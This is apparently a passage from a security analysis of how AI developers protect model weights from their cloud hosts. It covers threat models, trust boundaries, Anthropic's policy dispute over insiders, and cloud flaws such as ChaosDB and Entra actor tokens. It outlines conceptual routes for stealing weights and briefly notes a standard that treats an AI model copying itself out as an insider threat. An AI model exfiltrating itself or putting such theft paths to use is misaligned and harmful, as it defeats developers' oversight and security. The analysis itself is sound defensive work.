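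A hyperscaler's security staff is far larger than an average company's, which makes an attack harder, but this alone doesn't justify lowering the scores. The scores also reflect whether an attacker would accept the cost and risk, and a provider with thousands of valuable customers justifies a much greater effort. In addition, each score describes a single operation, and a hyperscaler faces many. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success, 100 independent attempts would have about an 87% chance of producing at least one success, though a successful attack on the provider might not reach any particular tenant's weights.

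The experts also disagreed most about the categories that attacks on the provider tend to fall into. According to RAND, they differed little over software flaws and stolen credentials but widely over supply chains, physical access, side channels and human intelligence. The published score is roughly the middle of their opinions and doesn't show how much they disagreed.

For these reasons, a developer assessing a hyperscaler will learn more from the record of actual breaches than from the scores. The record is short and incomplete, but it covers hyperscalers.

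### Two threat models from 2026

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the method from weights to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that make AI systems more capable or efficient. With help from 20 experts, they identified 44 vectors in the same nine categories. Six are new: leaks by former employees, coaxing information out of staff, surveillance from outside the organisation, surveillance from inside it, looking over someone's shoulder, and poisoning training data so that a model later reveals insights. The cloud provider still has no entry. The supply chain category again has one vector for services and equipment and one for vendors with access.

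The omission matters less for insights than for weights. Insights exist on laptops, in documents and in people's heads, and a researcher can explain some of them in a short conversation, so the provider is one of many places where they might leak. But a developer that rents its computers may keep every copy of its weights on a provider's machines. The newer list also doesn't replace the older one, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect a developer to meet a suitable security level for its weights first and then add protections for its insights.

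They also published a test for what belongs on the list, which helps in judging whether the provider deserves an entry. A vector must directly help an attacker reach the insights, be feasible, need defences that other vectors don't, and be clearly distinguishable from the rest by security professionals. It must also either differ from the 2024 vectors or need changes to suit insights.

If the test is applied to weights instead of insights, a compromise of the cloud provider does well. It can bring a thief closer to the files, and Storm-0558 showed that intruders can steal and use a hyperscaler's signing key. Keeping encryption keys outside the cloud defends against a dishonest or compromised host but not against a bugged printer. Security professionals already distinguish provider breaches from customer breaches. The "services and equipment" entry is of little use as a checklist item because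 it also covers printers and air conditioning, so a developer can deal with most of it without getting to the cloud. This answers the best objection to a new entry, which is that "services and equipment" already covers the provider and the new entry would not really differ from the 2024 vectors.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) starts from only the strongest attacker, RAND's OC5, which has 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. The document is a first draft from a non-profit task force that wants frontier developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It covers sabotage and disruption as well as theft, and it protects models, the data going into and out of them, research, and software. It also counts an AI model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider.

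The draft lists insider threats, supply chain compromise, physical intrusion, network exploitation, side channels, and inputs designed to subvert AI systems. This list also omits the cloud provider, but the draft addresses it indirectly. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to protect a model even if an attacker controls the surrounding server, intercepts data passing between chips, or physically attacks the hardware. An intruder in the provider's systems or a dishonest employee could do any of these things. A chip that met the requirement would protect the weights whoever the attacker was, so the developer would not have to decide in advance whether to trust the provider.

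Current chips don't meet this requirement. Thiergart and colleagues point out that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a protected area in the server's main processor, and that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. Until chips meet the requirement, a developer needs to know who controls the server.

### Splitting a vector into two entries

A developer can make up for the missing entry without writing a new list. For each vector, it works out who operates the control that would stop the attack. If the developer operates one such control and the provider operates another, it splits the vector into a customer-side and a provider-side entry. For each of the two entries, it then records the attacker, the layer the attacker reaches, the control, who operates the control, and the evidence that the control works.

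Many developers run their own sign-in system, and an intruder in the developer's network might steal the key that signs its tokens. The developer can keep that key in tamper-resistant hardware, replace it regularly and hire testers to try to steal it. The cloud provider has signing keys too, but only the provider can store and replace those safely, so the developer has to rely largely on what the provider says about them.

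The table applies the method to four of RAND's vectors, for a hypothetical developer that serves a model from virtual machines at a hyperscaler.

| Vector and side | Attacker | Layer reached | Control | Operator | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing secret, customer | Intruder in the developer's network | Tenant software | Key in tamper-resistant hardware, with regular replacement | Developer | Its own logs and intrusion tests |
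| Signing secret, provider | Intruder in the provider's network | Identity system | Automatic key replacement, and checks on which accounts each key covers | Provider | The provider's statements; both controls were missing in the Storm-0558 case |
| Side channel, customer | Malicious code in another of the developer's own jobs | Tenant software | Machines that run nothing but the model | Developer | Its records of what runs where |
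| Side channel, provider | Another tenant on the same server | Hypervisor, or the hardware below it | Servers reserved for one tenant | Provider | The contract; the developer may be unable to see its neighbours |
| Physical access, customer | Intruder posing as a cleaner in the developer's office | Tenant software, through a staff computer | Guards, badge readers, and no weights on office computers | Developer | Staged break-ins |
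| Physical access, provider | Technician or intruder in the data centre | Premises and firmware | Locked rooms, escorts and entry logs | Provider or its landlord | An auditor's report, or a visit if the contract allows one |
| Vendor with access, customer | Intruder at a contractor that the developer hired | Tenant software | Narrow permissions that expire | Developer | Its own access logs |
| Vendor with access, provider | Intruder at a contractor that the provider hired | Control plane or firmware | The provider's checks on its contractors | Provider | Often only the contract |

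The developer can test every customer-side control itself, but for the provider's controls it mostly has to rely on what others tell it. The provider's controls aren't necessarily worse, since a hyperscaler probably guards its data centres better than a young AI company guards its office. The last column lists the evidence the developer can ask for.

RAND's scores shouldn't go in the provider-side rows, because they are based on the wrong kind of victim. It is more useful to look for a second control that the developer could run itself if the provider's control failed. The developer can guard against a stolen provider key by holding its own encryption key outside the cloud, at least for archived checkpoints. Confidential computing is the obvious candidate against a technician with probes, but vendors don't claim that the commercial versions withstand physical attacks. That row has no good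 second control yet, so the developer has to accept the risk or find hosting with tighter control of the building.

Splitting all 38 vectors into developer-side and provider-side versions would produce 76 entries, many of them pointless. For example, an attacker needs only an ordinary account with the developer to copy a model by training another on its answers, so a provider-side entry for that attack would usually add nothing.

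The operator column can also help a developer check whether its layers of defence are independent. RAND requires two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. A developer's storage permissions and its encryption of stored weights amount to only one layer if the provider's identity system decides both who can read the file and who can use the key, because one forged token could defeat both.

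## Deciding whether the provider counts as trusted

A developer that knows which controls its cloud provider operates still has to decide how far to rely on them. Security engineers call this drawing a trust boundary, which separates the people and systems a plan relies on from those it must withstand. The developer can put the provider inside the boundary, put it outside, or trust the company but expect attackers to get into the provider's systems.

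A developer that fully trusts its provider treats the provider's staff and systems as if they were its own. The developer can then use the provider's encryption keys, sign-in system and managed model services, and rent whatever chips are available, but it accepts that whoever controls the provider's machines can read the weights. Its remaining work is mostly choosing the provider carefully and reading the provider's audit reports.

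A developer that trusts the provider's intentions but not its security assumes that someone will break in. It keeps the keys to archived checkpoints outside the provider, copies its access logs to a place the provider can't edit, and plans how to move or shut down its models quickly. It can also plant fake model weights. No legitimate program has a reason to open such a file, so an attempt to read it is a good warning of a break-in. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, lists fake weights among the security measures it was planning in October 2024.

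If an intruder took over all of the provider's systems, they could do anything the provider could, and trusting only the provider's intentions would protect running models no better than trusting it fully. The approach helps because real intruders usually control only some of the systems, and everyone else at the provider wants them out.

The strictest choice is to give the provider nothing it can read. The developer encrypts the weights before they reach the provider and releases the key only to a protected area of a chip. The developer first checks the chip's attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about the firmware and code it is running. Anthropic has published a paper on what this would require for inference. The developer gives up managed model services and any chip without suitable protection, and has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider.

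A developer can make different choices for different copies of the weights. Many developers could encrypt archived copies before upload, which is enough to keep the provider from reading them, and trust the provider's intentions for running copies.

### Four attackers inside the provider

The choices differ most when the attacker has help from inside the provider. The table applies if the developer has carried out each choice competently.

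| Attacker | Full trust | Trust in intentions | Nothing readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside intruder who controls part of the identity system or control plane | Only the provider's defences protect the weights | Archived copies stay safe, but running copies may not | Weights stay safe if the chip's protection works and the developer guards its keys |
| Rogue technician acting alone | Only the provider's supervision protects the weights | The developer's own alarms add to that supervision | Software access reveals nothing, but probes on the hardware might |
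| Team with an executive's backing | No protection | Archived copies stay safe, but the provider's alarms go to people who may be in on the theft | Running copies depend on the chip's resistance to a long physical attack |
| State that has breached the provider | Only the provider's defences protect the weights | Archived copies stay safe, and the developer may limit how long the state can copy the rest | The state has to attack the chip, its supplier or the developer |

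In the Storm-0558 breach, Microsoft helped the victims but at first misread the attack. A customer can expect an honest provider to help after a breach, but not necessarily to work out quickly what went wrong.

A technician acting alone is in some ways the easiest of the four to stop. Pulling a server from the rack yields little, because GPU memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off. The technician has to tap a running machine or get into its software, then remove terabytes of data without a colleague noticing. Cameras, escorts and a rule that nobody works on a server alone make this harder, and the provider has strong reasons to use them.

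With an executive's backing, a team inside the provider can avoid most of those obstacles. It can alter the access logs, send the guards elsewhere and take as long as it needs. Giving the provider nothing it can read is the only choice meant to withstand this, and commercial chips can't yet guarantee that for running models. At present, a developer's main protections against its provider's leadership are the law and the damage exposure would do to the provider's business.

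A state may have more skill and patience than any corporate team, but it usually has to hide from the provider's management, so it can still get caught. It could also bribe a technician and combine the technician's access with its own. A government might instead compel the provider by legal order, which is a separate question because the provider would be obeying the law and might be unable to tell its customer.

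### The dispute over Anthropic's policy

In November 2025, a public argument broke out over whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, promised to protect its model weights from the companies that host them. The version then in force, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophe without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic had also committed to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place.

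The relevant protections were the ASL-3 Security Standard, where ASL stands for "AI Safety Level". Under it, Anthropic was to be "highly protected" against most attackers who might try to steal weights. Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) argued that it probably wasn't. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, reasoned from four premises:

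1. The standard covers corporate espionage teams, including any at the companies that host Claude.
2. Claude's weights sit in many ordinary Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres.
3. With a senior executive's backing, a team at one of those companies would have virtually unlimited physical access to the machines.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty.

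If all four are true, Anthropic was not meeting its standard. Habryka complained that Anthropic wasn't doing something it had promised, though he didn't consider the hosting arrangements especially reckless.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. He would not discuss particular partnerships, and he denied Habryka's conclusion without saying which premise was wrong. Habryka asked whether Clinton meant that none of the three companies could extract the weights even if its executives wanted to. According to Habryka, Clinton's short answer was that a May 2025 revision of the policy had already dealt with the concern.

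That revision amended a footnote to exclude "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers that the standard had to stop, which Anthropic called a minor change. The policy defined them as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, argued that this put Habryka's scenario out of scope. In his view, people at a partner company who have authorised access are naturally insiders too, and a definition from CISA seemed to support this.

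Habryka took "insider" to mean an Anthropic employee or, at most, a contractor, and had asked between five and fifteen people, all of whom found Karnofsky's reading unnatural. RAND's usage doesn't settle the question. Someone in the discussion searched its 2024 report and found the phrase "insider threats (e.g., company employees)", which could include others, but RAND mentions only employees nearly everywhere else.

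Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's definition would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, while readers of the policy would have expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted this and thought most of the people covered worked at Anthropic. If each person covered had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of attempting a theft in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt that year would be about 1% with 100 people and 26% with 3,000.

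Habryka and Karnofsky were partly counting different things. Habryka was counting people who could reach the machines, as the policy's wording suggested, while Karnofsky meant people with permission to access the weights. Karnofsky admitted he did not know why the policy was worded that way. Karnofsky's clarification helped Habryka's case, because under his meaning a data centre manager who can reach the machines but has no permission to access the weights would not be a sophisticated insider, so the exclusion would not apply.

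Karnofsky ultimately held that the standard covered staff without permission and that, as far as he knew, Anthropic was highly protected against them. By then the two mostly agreed on the first point and were arguing about whether those staff could succeed.

Habryka has the better reading of the text. The policy listed "internal employees" among the attackers in scope, and Anthropic's published reason for the May 2025 change was that the "relatively small number of employees" capable of theft hardly affected the risk. Karnofsky also argued that a company has its own reasons to keep its insiders few and to vet them, so further protection against them adds little. But Anthropic doesn't hire Amazon's technicians and can't dismiss them, so this argument doesn't apply to them.

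Habryka inferred that Claude's weights were in ordinary data centres because many Amazon and Google cloud regions offered Claude and Anthropic had a new partnership to offer it on Microsoft's cloud. Nobody at Anthropic denied that the three companies hosted the weights. It is less certain that the data centres were ordinary. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic had its own cameras or tamper-proof records of who approached the machines, but a customer of that size might have negotiated special terms. Clinton's silence about partnerships is compatible with either possibility.

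Karnofsky doubted that any executive would arrange access, more than he disputed that one could. He saw no reason to think that these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners. Habryka also thought an attempt unlikely. The post's discussion includes a guess that there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of the theft, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. Habryka thought the low probability didn't resolve the problem with the policy, because Anthropic had promised protection against a class of attackers without making an exception for those who were unlikely to try.

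Habryka's main evidence on whether access to the machines is enough to steal the weights was Anthropic's own paper on confidential inference, which describes protections that data centres did not have as standard. Karnofsky guessed, without confidence, that people who could log in to the same machines but had no permission to access the weights would find theft quite difficult. Another participant pointed to Amazon's Nitro System, which Amazon designed so that none of its staff can log in to a customer's machine. The participant also cited an outside review by the security company NCC Group, which found no gaps in this claim.

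Nitro is a serious defense against an administrator who misuses a login, and probably against most technicians. It is a weaker defense against a team that can open the server and attach probes while the model runs, and it is not evidence about the security of Google's or Microsoft's machines. Habryka is therefore probably right about a team with time and an executive's protection, though nobody in the exchange showed that such a team could steal the weights from the hardware Anthropic rents.

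Together, the premises make a good case that Anthropic had promised more security against its hosts than it could deliver, but they don't prove a breach. They also don't establish the broader claim at the start of Habryka's post, that a developer's weight security is at most as good as its provider's. That claim holds when the developer gives the provider full trust, but it would not hold if the provider could read nothing.

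### Anthropic's position since the rewrite

Habryka suggested three changes to the policy, in order of preference: openly exempt the major compute providers, find another word for the people Anthropic wanted to exclude, or at least define "insider". Anthropic instead rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and dropped the disputed list of attackers.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, doesn't name any hosting company. Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, but presents anything stronger as a recommendation for the whole industry, which it can't commit to following alone. For AI that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons, or could automate AI research, it recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4. A designated officer reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for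 consistency with the policy, so someone at Anthropic should be considering these questions when the company signs with a new host.

The list of attackers still appears in another document. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's latest risk assessment, reports that the ASL-3 protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate espionage. Sophisticated insiders are out of scope, as are states that use new chains of unknown software flaws. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer currently meets the higher standard of stopping them. A criminal who breaks into a cloud provider is therefore in scope. Whether the provider's own technicians and executives are in scope still depends on who counts as an insider.

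The same risk assessment describes the provider as a growing problem because Anthropic, as it adds computing capacity, spreads its weights across providers whose security is at different stages of development. ai.rud.is lists ten controls that Anthropic describes, including limits on outgoing bandwidth, approval by two people before anyone touches the weights, hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud accounts, and restrictions on where in cloud storage data can go. Many of these govern requests made through Anthropic's own accounts, so they would help a lot against a thief with a stolen employee password but less against one who controls the underlying machine. Anthropic has redacted its caveats about six of the ten controls without identifying which six, so an outsider can't tell whether any of those caveats concern the hosts.

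In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the same assessment, Zvi complains that weight security is "still stuck at ASL-3" while the models have become much more capable. The complaint is fair, but the label is a poor measure of progress because Anthropic may have strengthened individual controls without changing it.

An incident from April 2026 illustrates why the definition of an insider should include people who aren't employees. Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get an access key, which let them use unreleased models for about two weeks. They did not reach any weights, and Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of finding out. The contractors had a legitimate role in Anthropic's supply chain, but another company had hired and vetted them, which is also true of a cloud provider's technicians.

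For such companies, Anthropic relies partly on contracts, which require vendors that host its data or infrastructure to keep a documented security programme, undergo independent audits and hold recognised certifications (Anthropic, 2026). These conditions are sensible for a provider that Anthropic trusts to act in good faith. They would do little to stop an executive who had decided to cheat and who could influence what the auditors see.

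Anthropic has long held that providers' security is a matter for governments as well as customers. Its early post *Frontier Model Security* proposed that governments require secure development practices from their cloud providers, as well as from AI companies, because so many developers run on those providers' infrastructure.

### When the host is also a competitor

Google is the hardest of these companies to classify because it hosts Claude, which competes with its own Gemini. Google has no outside provider to worry about for its own weights. It still has to stop intruders and rogue technicians, but a team with its executives' backing would be taking something those executives already control.

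Google is one of the few companies with both a strong commercial reason to want Claude's weights and enough chips to use them. It also has a great deal to lose, because customers would have reason to leave a cloud provider that stole from one of them. Amazon and Microsoft develop models too, so they have a similar conflict of interest.

In a related exchange on Twitter, Habryka tried to show how theft might look worthwhile. If 30% of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, and stealing a rival's weights made that ten percentage points more likely, the expected gain would be 3% of the company's value. With a 10% chance of getting caught, the theft would pay only if exposure cost the company less than 30% of its value. A critic objected that this wasn't a business calculation, since the executives involved could go to prison. Habryka replied that Volkswagen's executives had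 committed fraud over diesel emissions for a smaller gain.

The critic is more persuasive about the present. Habryka deliberately chose numbers that favor the thief, and everyone who took part in a theft on this scale would have to stay silent. A small team might find it hard to use a stolen model in secret, since the obvious uses, selling it or training a successor, involve many more people. But the risk to the developer grows as models become more valuable, so a trust decision made in 2025 may not suit the models of 2027.

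In its current recommendations for AI that can automate research, Anthropic suggests that rival companies under a credible, industry-wide safety regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. This makes sense if the purpose is to prevent catastrophe, since a rival with strong safeguards would be a less dangerous thief than a terrorist group. But it would be a poor guide for a developer that also wants to protect its investment. Such a regime also would not make Google's data centres harder for a foreign state to enter, so Anthropic would still have to worry about intruders there even if it trusted Google's intentions.

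### Other developers' frameworks

The other large developers have similar frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve such frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve for each criterion would have scored 54%.

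The dispute over "insiders" arose from the framework that scored best. These scores cover far more than weight security, and they measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. The wording of the commitments is more relevant to hosting. Stelling and colleagues found commitments too vague for an outsider to judge whether a company had kept them, and found that companies tended to promise to develop protections instead of specifying them in advance.

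The versions that the other leading developers published in 2025 described security in broad terms. OpenAI tied stronger security controls to models that crossed its "High" capability threshold. Meta called for protection against hacking and theft for its riskiest models. Google DeepMind expressed its recommendations in RAND's security levels, which brings in RAND's conditions on cloud hosting and its ambiguity about whether the host is a third party. A developer could meet goals like these whether it trusted its provider fully or not at all.

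Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Anthropic uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet that law, and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. The risk of a fine gives every developer a reason to promise less or to word its promises more vaguely.

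A developer could settle most of the argument over whether cloud providers count as trusted without revealing anything useful to a thief. It would need to state whether it counts a provider's staff among the attackers its security must stop, and whether that includes staff who are following their executives' orders.

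## Tracing the provider's identity systems and control plane

A dedicated cluster keeps other customers off a developer's machines, but the developer still has to fetch its weights through the provider's login, permission, storage and key-management systems. In most clouds, those systems serve every customer in a region, including those with dedicated hardware. An intruder who controls one of these systems may be able to steal the weights without accessing the dedicated machines.

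### One request for a checkpoint

Suppose a server in a dedicated cluster restarts and has to load a two-terabyte model from the provider's storage. The details differ between providers, but the request usually goes through six steps, and a provider-side attacker could interfere with any of them.

1. The server proves its identity to the provider's identity system and receives a token that expires within hours. An attacker with the signing key can skip this step and forge a token. An attacker in the control plane can give the server's identity to a different machine.
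2. The server sends the token to the storage service, which checks the signature. A mistake in that check can let in a token that should have failed, as happened with email in the Storm-0558 breach.
3. The storage service looks up the access rules for the file. The tenant writes these rules but the provider stores them, so an attacker in the control plane could add one.
4. The storage service gets the key that decrypts the file. It keeps this data key in encrypted form and sends it to the key-management service, which decrypts it with a master key and sends it back. An attacker who can pose as the storage service could obtain data keys the same way.
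5. The storage service decrypts the file and sends it to the server. Whoever controls the storage software can keep a copy.
6. The provider logs the request. An attacker who controls the logging system can delete the entry.

A false approval at one of the first three steps is especially useful to a thief because every later step works as designed. The storage service decrypts the file, and the log records an ordinary read by an authorised account.

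The fourth step often protects less than tenants expect. On Amazon's cloud, an account needs permission to use the tenant's own key as well as permission to read the file encrypted with it, so a developer can withhold the key from nearly everyone. On Microsoft's and Google's clouds, the storage service normally holds permission to use the key and decrypts the file for anyone allowed to read it. Amazon's arrangement helps against an intruder with a limited account, but not against one with a signing key.

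### Flaws that crossed from one customer to another

Security researchers have found several flaws in these shared systems that could have given one customer access to others. The best known is ChaosDB, in Cosmos DB, a database service on Microsoft's Azure cloud. According to Wiz's *ChaosDB*, Microsoft had added Jupyter Notebook, a feature for charting data, and turned it on for all customers in February 2021. Configuration mistakes let code in one customer's notebook get into other customers' notebooks and collect the primary keys to their databases. These long-lived keys let their holder read, change or delete everything in the account. Wiz's researchers reported gaining complete access to the accounts of several thousand customers.

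Microsoft disabled the feature within 48 hours of hearing about the flaw in August 2021, but customers still had to replace their own keys, because any key copied before the fix would work until they did. Microsoft warned more than 30% of Cosmos DB customers, the ones it considered affected during the week or so that Wiz spent on its research. Wiz thought many more might be at risk because the flaw had been exploitable for at least months. Microsoft's *Update on the vulnerability in the Azure Cosmos DB Jupyter Notebook Feature* (2021) reported that neither outsiders nor the researchers had accessed customer data through the flaw. That could be true even though Wiz collected keys, since it may not have used them to open customers' databases.

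In November 2025 Wiz found a worse flaw in the same service, Cosmos DB. Wiz's *CosmosEscape*, published in July 2026, describes how the service turned one type of customer query into code and ran it on shared servers under restrictions that were too weak. From those servers the researchers reached a signing key that could fetch the primary key of any customer's Cosmos DB account in any region. They could also reach a directory that an attacker could have used to find a particular company's databases. Customers who had blocked public internet access to their databases were just as exposed, because the compromised servers enforced the block.

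Microsoft blocked the way in within two days but took until July 2026 to finish a new design that has no master key. It searched its access logs and found no unauthorised activity apart from the researchers' tests.

Developers don't normally keep weights in a database, so neither Cosmos DB flaw led directly to them. An indirect route is conceivable because Microsoft's identity system, Entra ID, stores data in Cosmos DB, and Wiz thinks those internal databases were potentially accessible too. Wiz raises the possibility of attacking the services built on them but doesn't report doing so. An early version of Wiz's AI vulnerability researcher helped with the work, so attackers and security companies may both soon find flaws like this more easily.

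The flaw the Cloud Security Alliance warned about offered the shortest path to weights and was in Entra ID itself. Dirk-jan Mollema, the security researcher who found it, traces it in *One Token to rule them all* to "actor tokens", which Microsoft had not publicly documented. Microsoft's own services used these tokens to act on a user's behalf when they exchanged data. An old programming interface to Entra ID accepted the tokens without properly checking which tenant they came from. Mollema could therefore use a token from a test tenant to act as any user of another tenant, including a Global Admin, the most powerful role. Mollema tried this only on test tenants.

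A Global Admin can take control of everything a company rents on Azure, which for an AI developer would include its storage and GPU machines. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.

A tenant could not have protected itself with stricter settings, because its sign-in rules didn't apply to actor tokens. Nobody could cancel a token during its 24-hour life, and issuing one left no log. An intruder could have read a company's user list and security settings without leaving a trace. Changing anything, such as who may open a storage account, would usually have left an entry in the company's audit log, but the change would have looked like a real administrator's work. A developer that had set an alert for every new grant of access to its weights might have noticed such a change.

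Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft had a fix running worldwide three days later. In August, it also stopped customers' applications from requesting actor tokens for the old interface. Microsoft found no abuse in its internal records, but customers can't confirm this because the interface didn't log reads. In a public notice in September, Microsoft said customers didn't need to do anything. SecurityWeek, a trade news site, objected that this wording hid a far greater threat.

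Microsoft's own services continued to use actor tokens with one another after the fix. In September 2025 Mollema complained that Microsoft had not revealed how many services still depended on them, and warned that a single leaked token could expose a whole tenant's data and leave little useful evidence. Outside customers can no longer exploit the flaw, but an intruder inside Microsoft might still want to steal such a token.

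Mollema also thought the attack would probably not have worked from Azure's public cloud against the separate clouds that Microsoft runs for some governments, because those have their own signing keys, but had no access to one to test this. If so, a separate identity system protects a developer from this kind of flaw, while reserved machines don't. That supports RAND's advice to use something like a government cloud at SL3.

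All three flaws were Microsoft's, but that is weak evidence that its competitors are safer. In 2021 Wiz mentioned three flaws in Amazon's services that had let anyone read from or write to other customers' accounts. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that cloud providers don't always publish a flaw if customers don't need to act on it. A provider with few published flaws may have a better design, or it may have attracted less research or disclosed less.

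### Support staff and digital escorts

A provider's engineers sometimes need access to the systems that serve customers, to repair a fault or install an update. Typically, an engineer opens a ticket, a colleague approves access for one task and a short time, and the system records what the engineer does. Microsoft and Google also offer an option that lets customers approve or refuse support staff's access to their data, with exceptions such as some emergencies.

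Customer approval is a good control on an employee who follows the procedure but asks for too much. It doesn't stop an intruder who bypasses the procedure, and it depends on the approver understanding the work.

Microsoft's work for the US Defense Department shows how badly that assumption can fail. The department requires everyone who handles its sensitive data to be a US citizen, national or permanent resident, but Microsoft's engineers work all over the world. In 2025 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, revealed that Microsoft had worked around this requirement for nearly a decade by using "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances. An engineer in China, for example, would describe a job and send the commands, and the escort would paste them into the government's cloud.

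One contractor, Insight Global, advertised an escort job starting at $18 an hour that required a security clearance but only preferred technical skills. Its team of about 50 handled hundreds of exchanges a month with engineers in China. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one escort told ProPublica. A former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system agreed that escorts would not recognise a harmful program with an innocent name, though he thought the engineers in China could disrupt only a limited range of systems.

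Microsoft replied that its foreign staff had no direct access to customer data and that an internal review called Lockbox checked whether requests were safe. The company would not explain how Lockbox worked. A former vice president who helped design the escort system argued that audit logs and other safeguards left minimal risk. ProPublica did not identify any attack that used the escorts, but this is weak evidence of safety if the escorts couldn't have recognised an attack.

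The customer's ignorance is just as relevant to AI developers. Microsoft said it had told the government about the escorts, but the security plan it gave the Defense Department, which ProPublica later obtained, did not mention its operations in China or foreign engineers. A former chief information officer of the department admitted he probably should have known. ProPublica also found a similar arrangement in a Microsoft cloud that the Justice Department's antitrust division had used.

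ProPublica reported that the Pentagon opened an investigation and demanded an outside audit. It also reported that in September 2025 the Pentagon banned its cloud suppliers from using China-based staff on Pentagon systems and required them to keep records of maintenance by foreign engineers. An AI developer has less bargaining power than the Pentagon and should not assume that it knows who runs commands on its provider's systems.

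### Designs that keep operators out

Amazon has tried to remove all staff access to customers' machines. Its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs its modern servers on the Nitro System, which combines special hardware with a small hypervisor and was introduced in 2017. According to AWS, no person or system can log in to a Nitro server or read the memory or encrypted disks of a customer's machine. Staff who maintain the server must use a limited set of commands, none of which can return customer data, and the system logs each use. AWSInsider (2024) reports that AWS makes the same promise for servers with GPUs or its own AI chips, Trainium and Inferentia.

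The main outside evidence for this is the review by the security company NCC Group that came up in the argument over Anthropic's policy. *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* lists seven claims that NCC Group confirmed, including that employees have no way to log in to a server or install code on it directly, and that servers may run only tested and signed software. Anthony Liguori, who wrote the article, is an AWS vice president, but NCC Group's full report is public.

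According to *Public Report* (Redford, 2023), AWS hired NCC Group in late 2022 to review Nitro's architecture. NCC Group published the results in May 2023. They are good evidence that the design has no back door for staff, but weaker evidence that every server in use today matches the design. A timeline of Nitro's milestones that AWS (2026) presented at a conference shows no later outside review.

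AWS has since added stronger evidence about one part of the system. *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (Saidi) describes a small component that is the only software on the server with access to customers' memory. AWS proved mathematically that this component prevents unauthorised reading of a virtual machine's data. So far, the proof covers every possible sequence of the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, which testing can't do. It assumes that the hardware and the compiler work correctly. AWS plans to let outsiders inspect the code and the proofs.

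The component is available on servers with Graviton5, Amazon's own general-purpose processor. A developer that rents GPU servers would need to ask whether those servers have it.

Nitro still requires trust in the people who write and release its software. According to AWS's *Change management for the Nitro System*, at least one colleague and one engineer with long experience of the service review every change, and the code must pass automatic checks that nobody can skip. These controls hinder a rogue engineer, but an executive who could replace the reviewers or rewrite the rules would be much harder to stop.

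Nitro also doesn't protect against a forged token. It keeps Amazon's operators out of the server, but an intruder who can pass as the developer doesn't need an operator's access, because the storage service would release the checkpoint to them as it would to the developer.

### Who holds the encryption key

Who holds the encryption key determines how much an intruder can do with a forged token. A tenant can leave the key to the provider, create its own in the provider's key-management service, or hold it outside the cloud.

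A tenant can hold the key outside the provider's systems in two ways. Amazon and Google let a tenant keep the master key on its own equipment and connect that equipment to the provider's key service, which then has to contact the tenant's equipment to decrypt a data key. The provider's storage service still decrypts the file. Alternatively, the tenant can encrypt the file before upload, so that the storage service never handles a readable copy.

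| Arrangement | Thief with a stolen disk | Intruder with a login that can read the file but not use the key | Intruder with a forged token for a fully authorised account | Intruder in the storage service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-managed key | Stopped | Usually not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Customer-managed key in the provider's service | Stopped | Stopped on Amazon's cloud, usually not on Microsoft's or Google's | Not stopped until the tenant disables the key | Can copy whatever the service decrypts |
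| Master key on the tenant's equipment | Stopped | Depends on the provider, as above | Stopped only if the tenant's equipment refuses the request | Can copy whatever the service decrypts, until the tenant cuts it off |
| Encryption before upload | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped, if the key is out of the account's reach | Stopped |

A customer-managed key therefore mainly protects against mistakes and logins with limited permissions. Providers often market it as control over one's own data, and the tenant does get a log of the key's use and the ability to disable it. But a thief who copies the weights in an afternoon will finish before most tenants disable the key.

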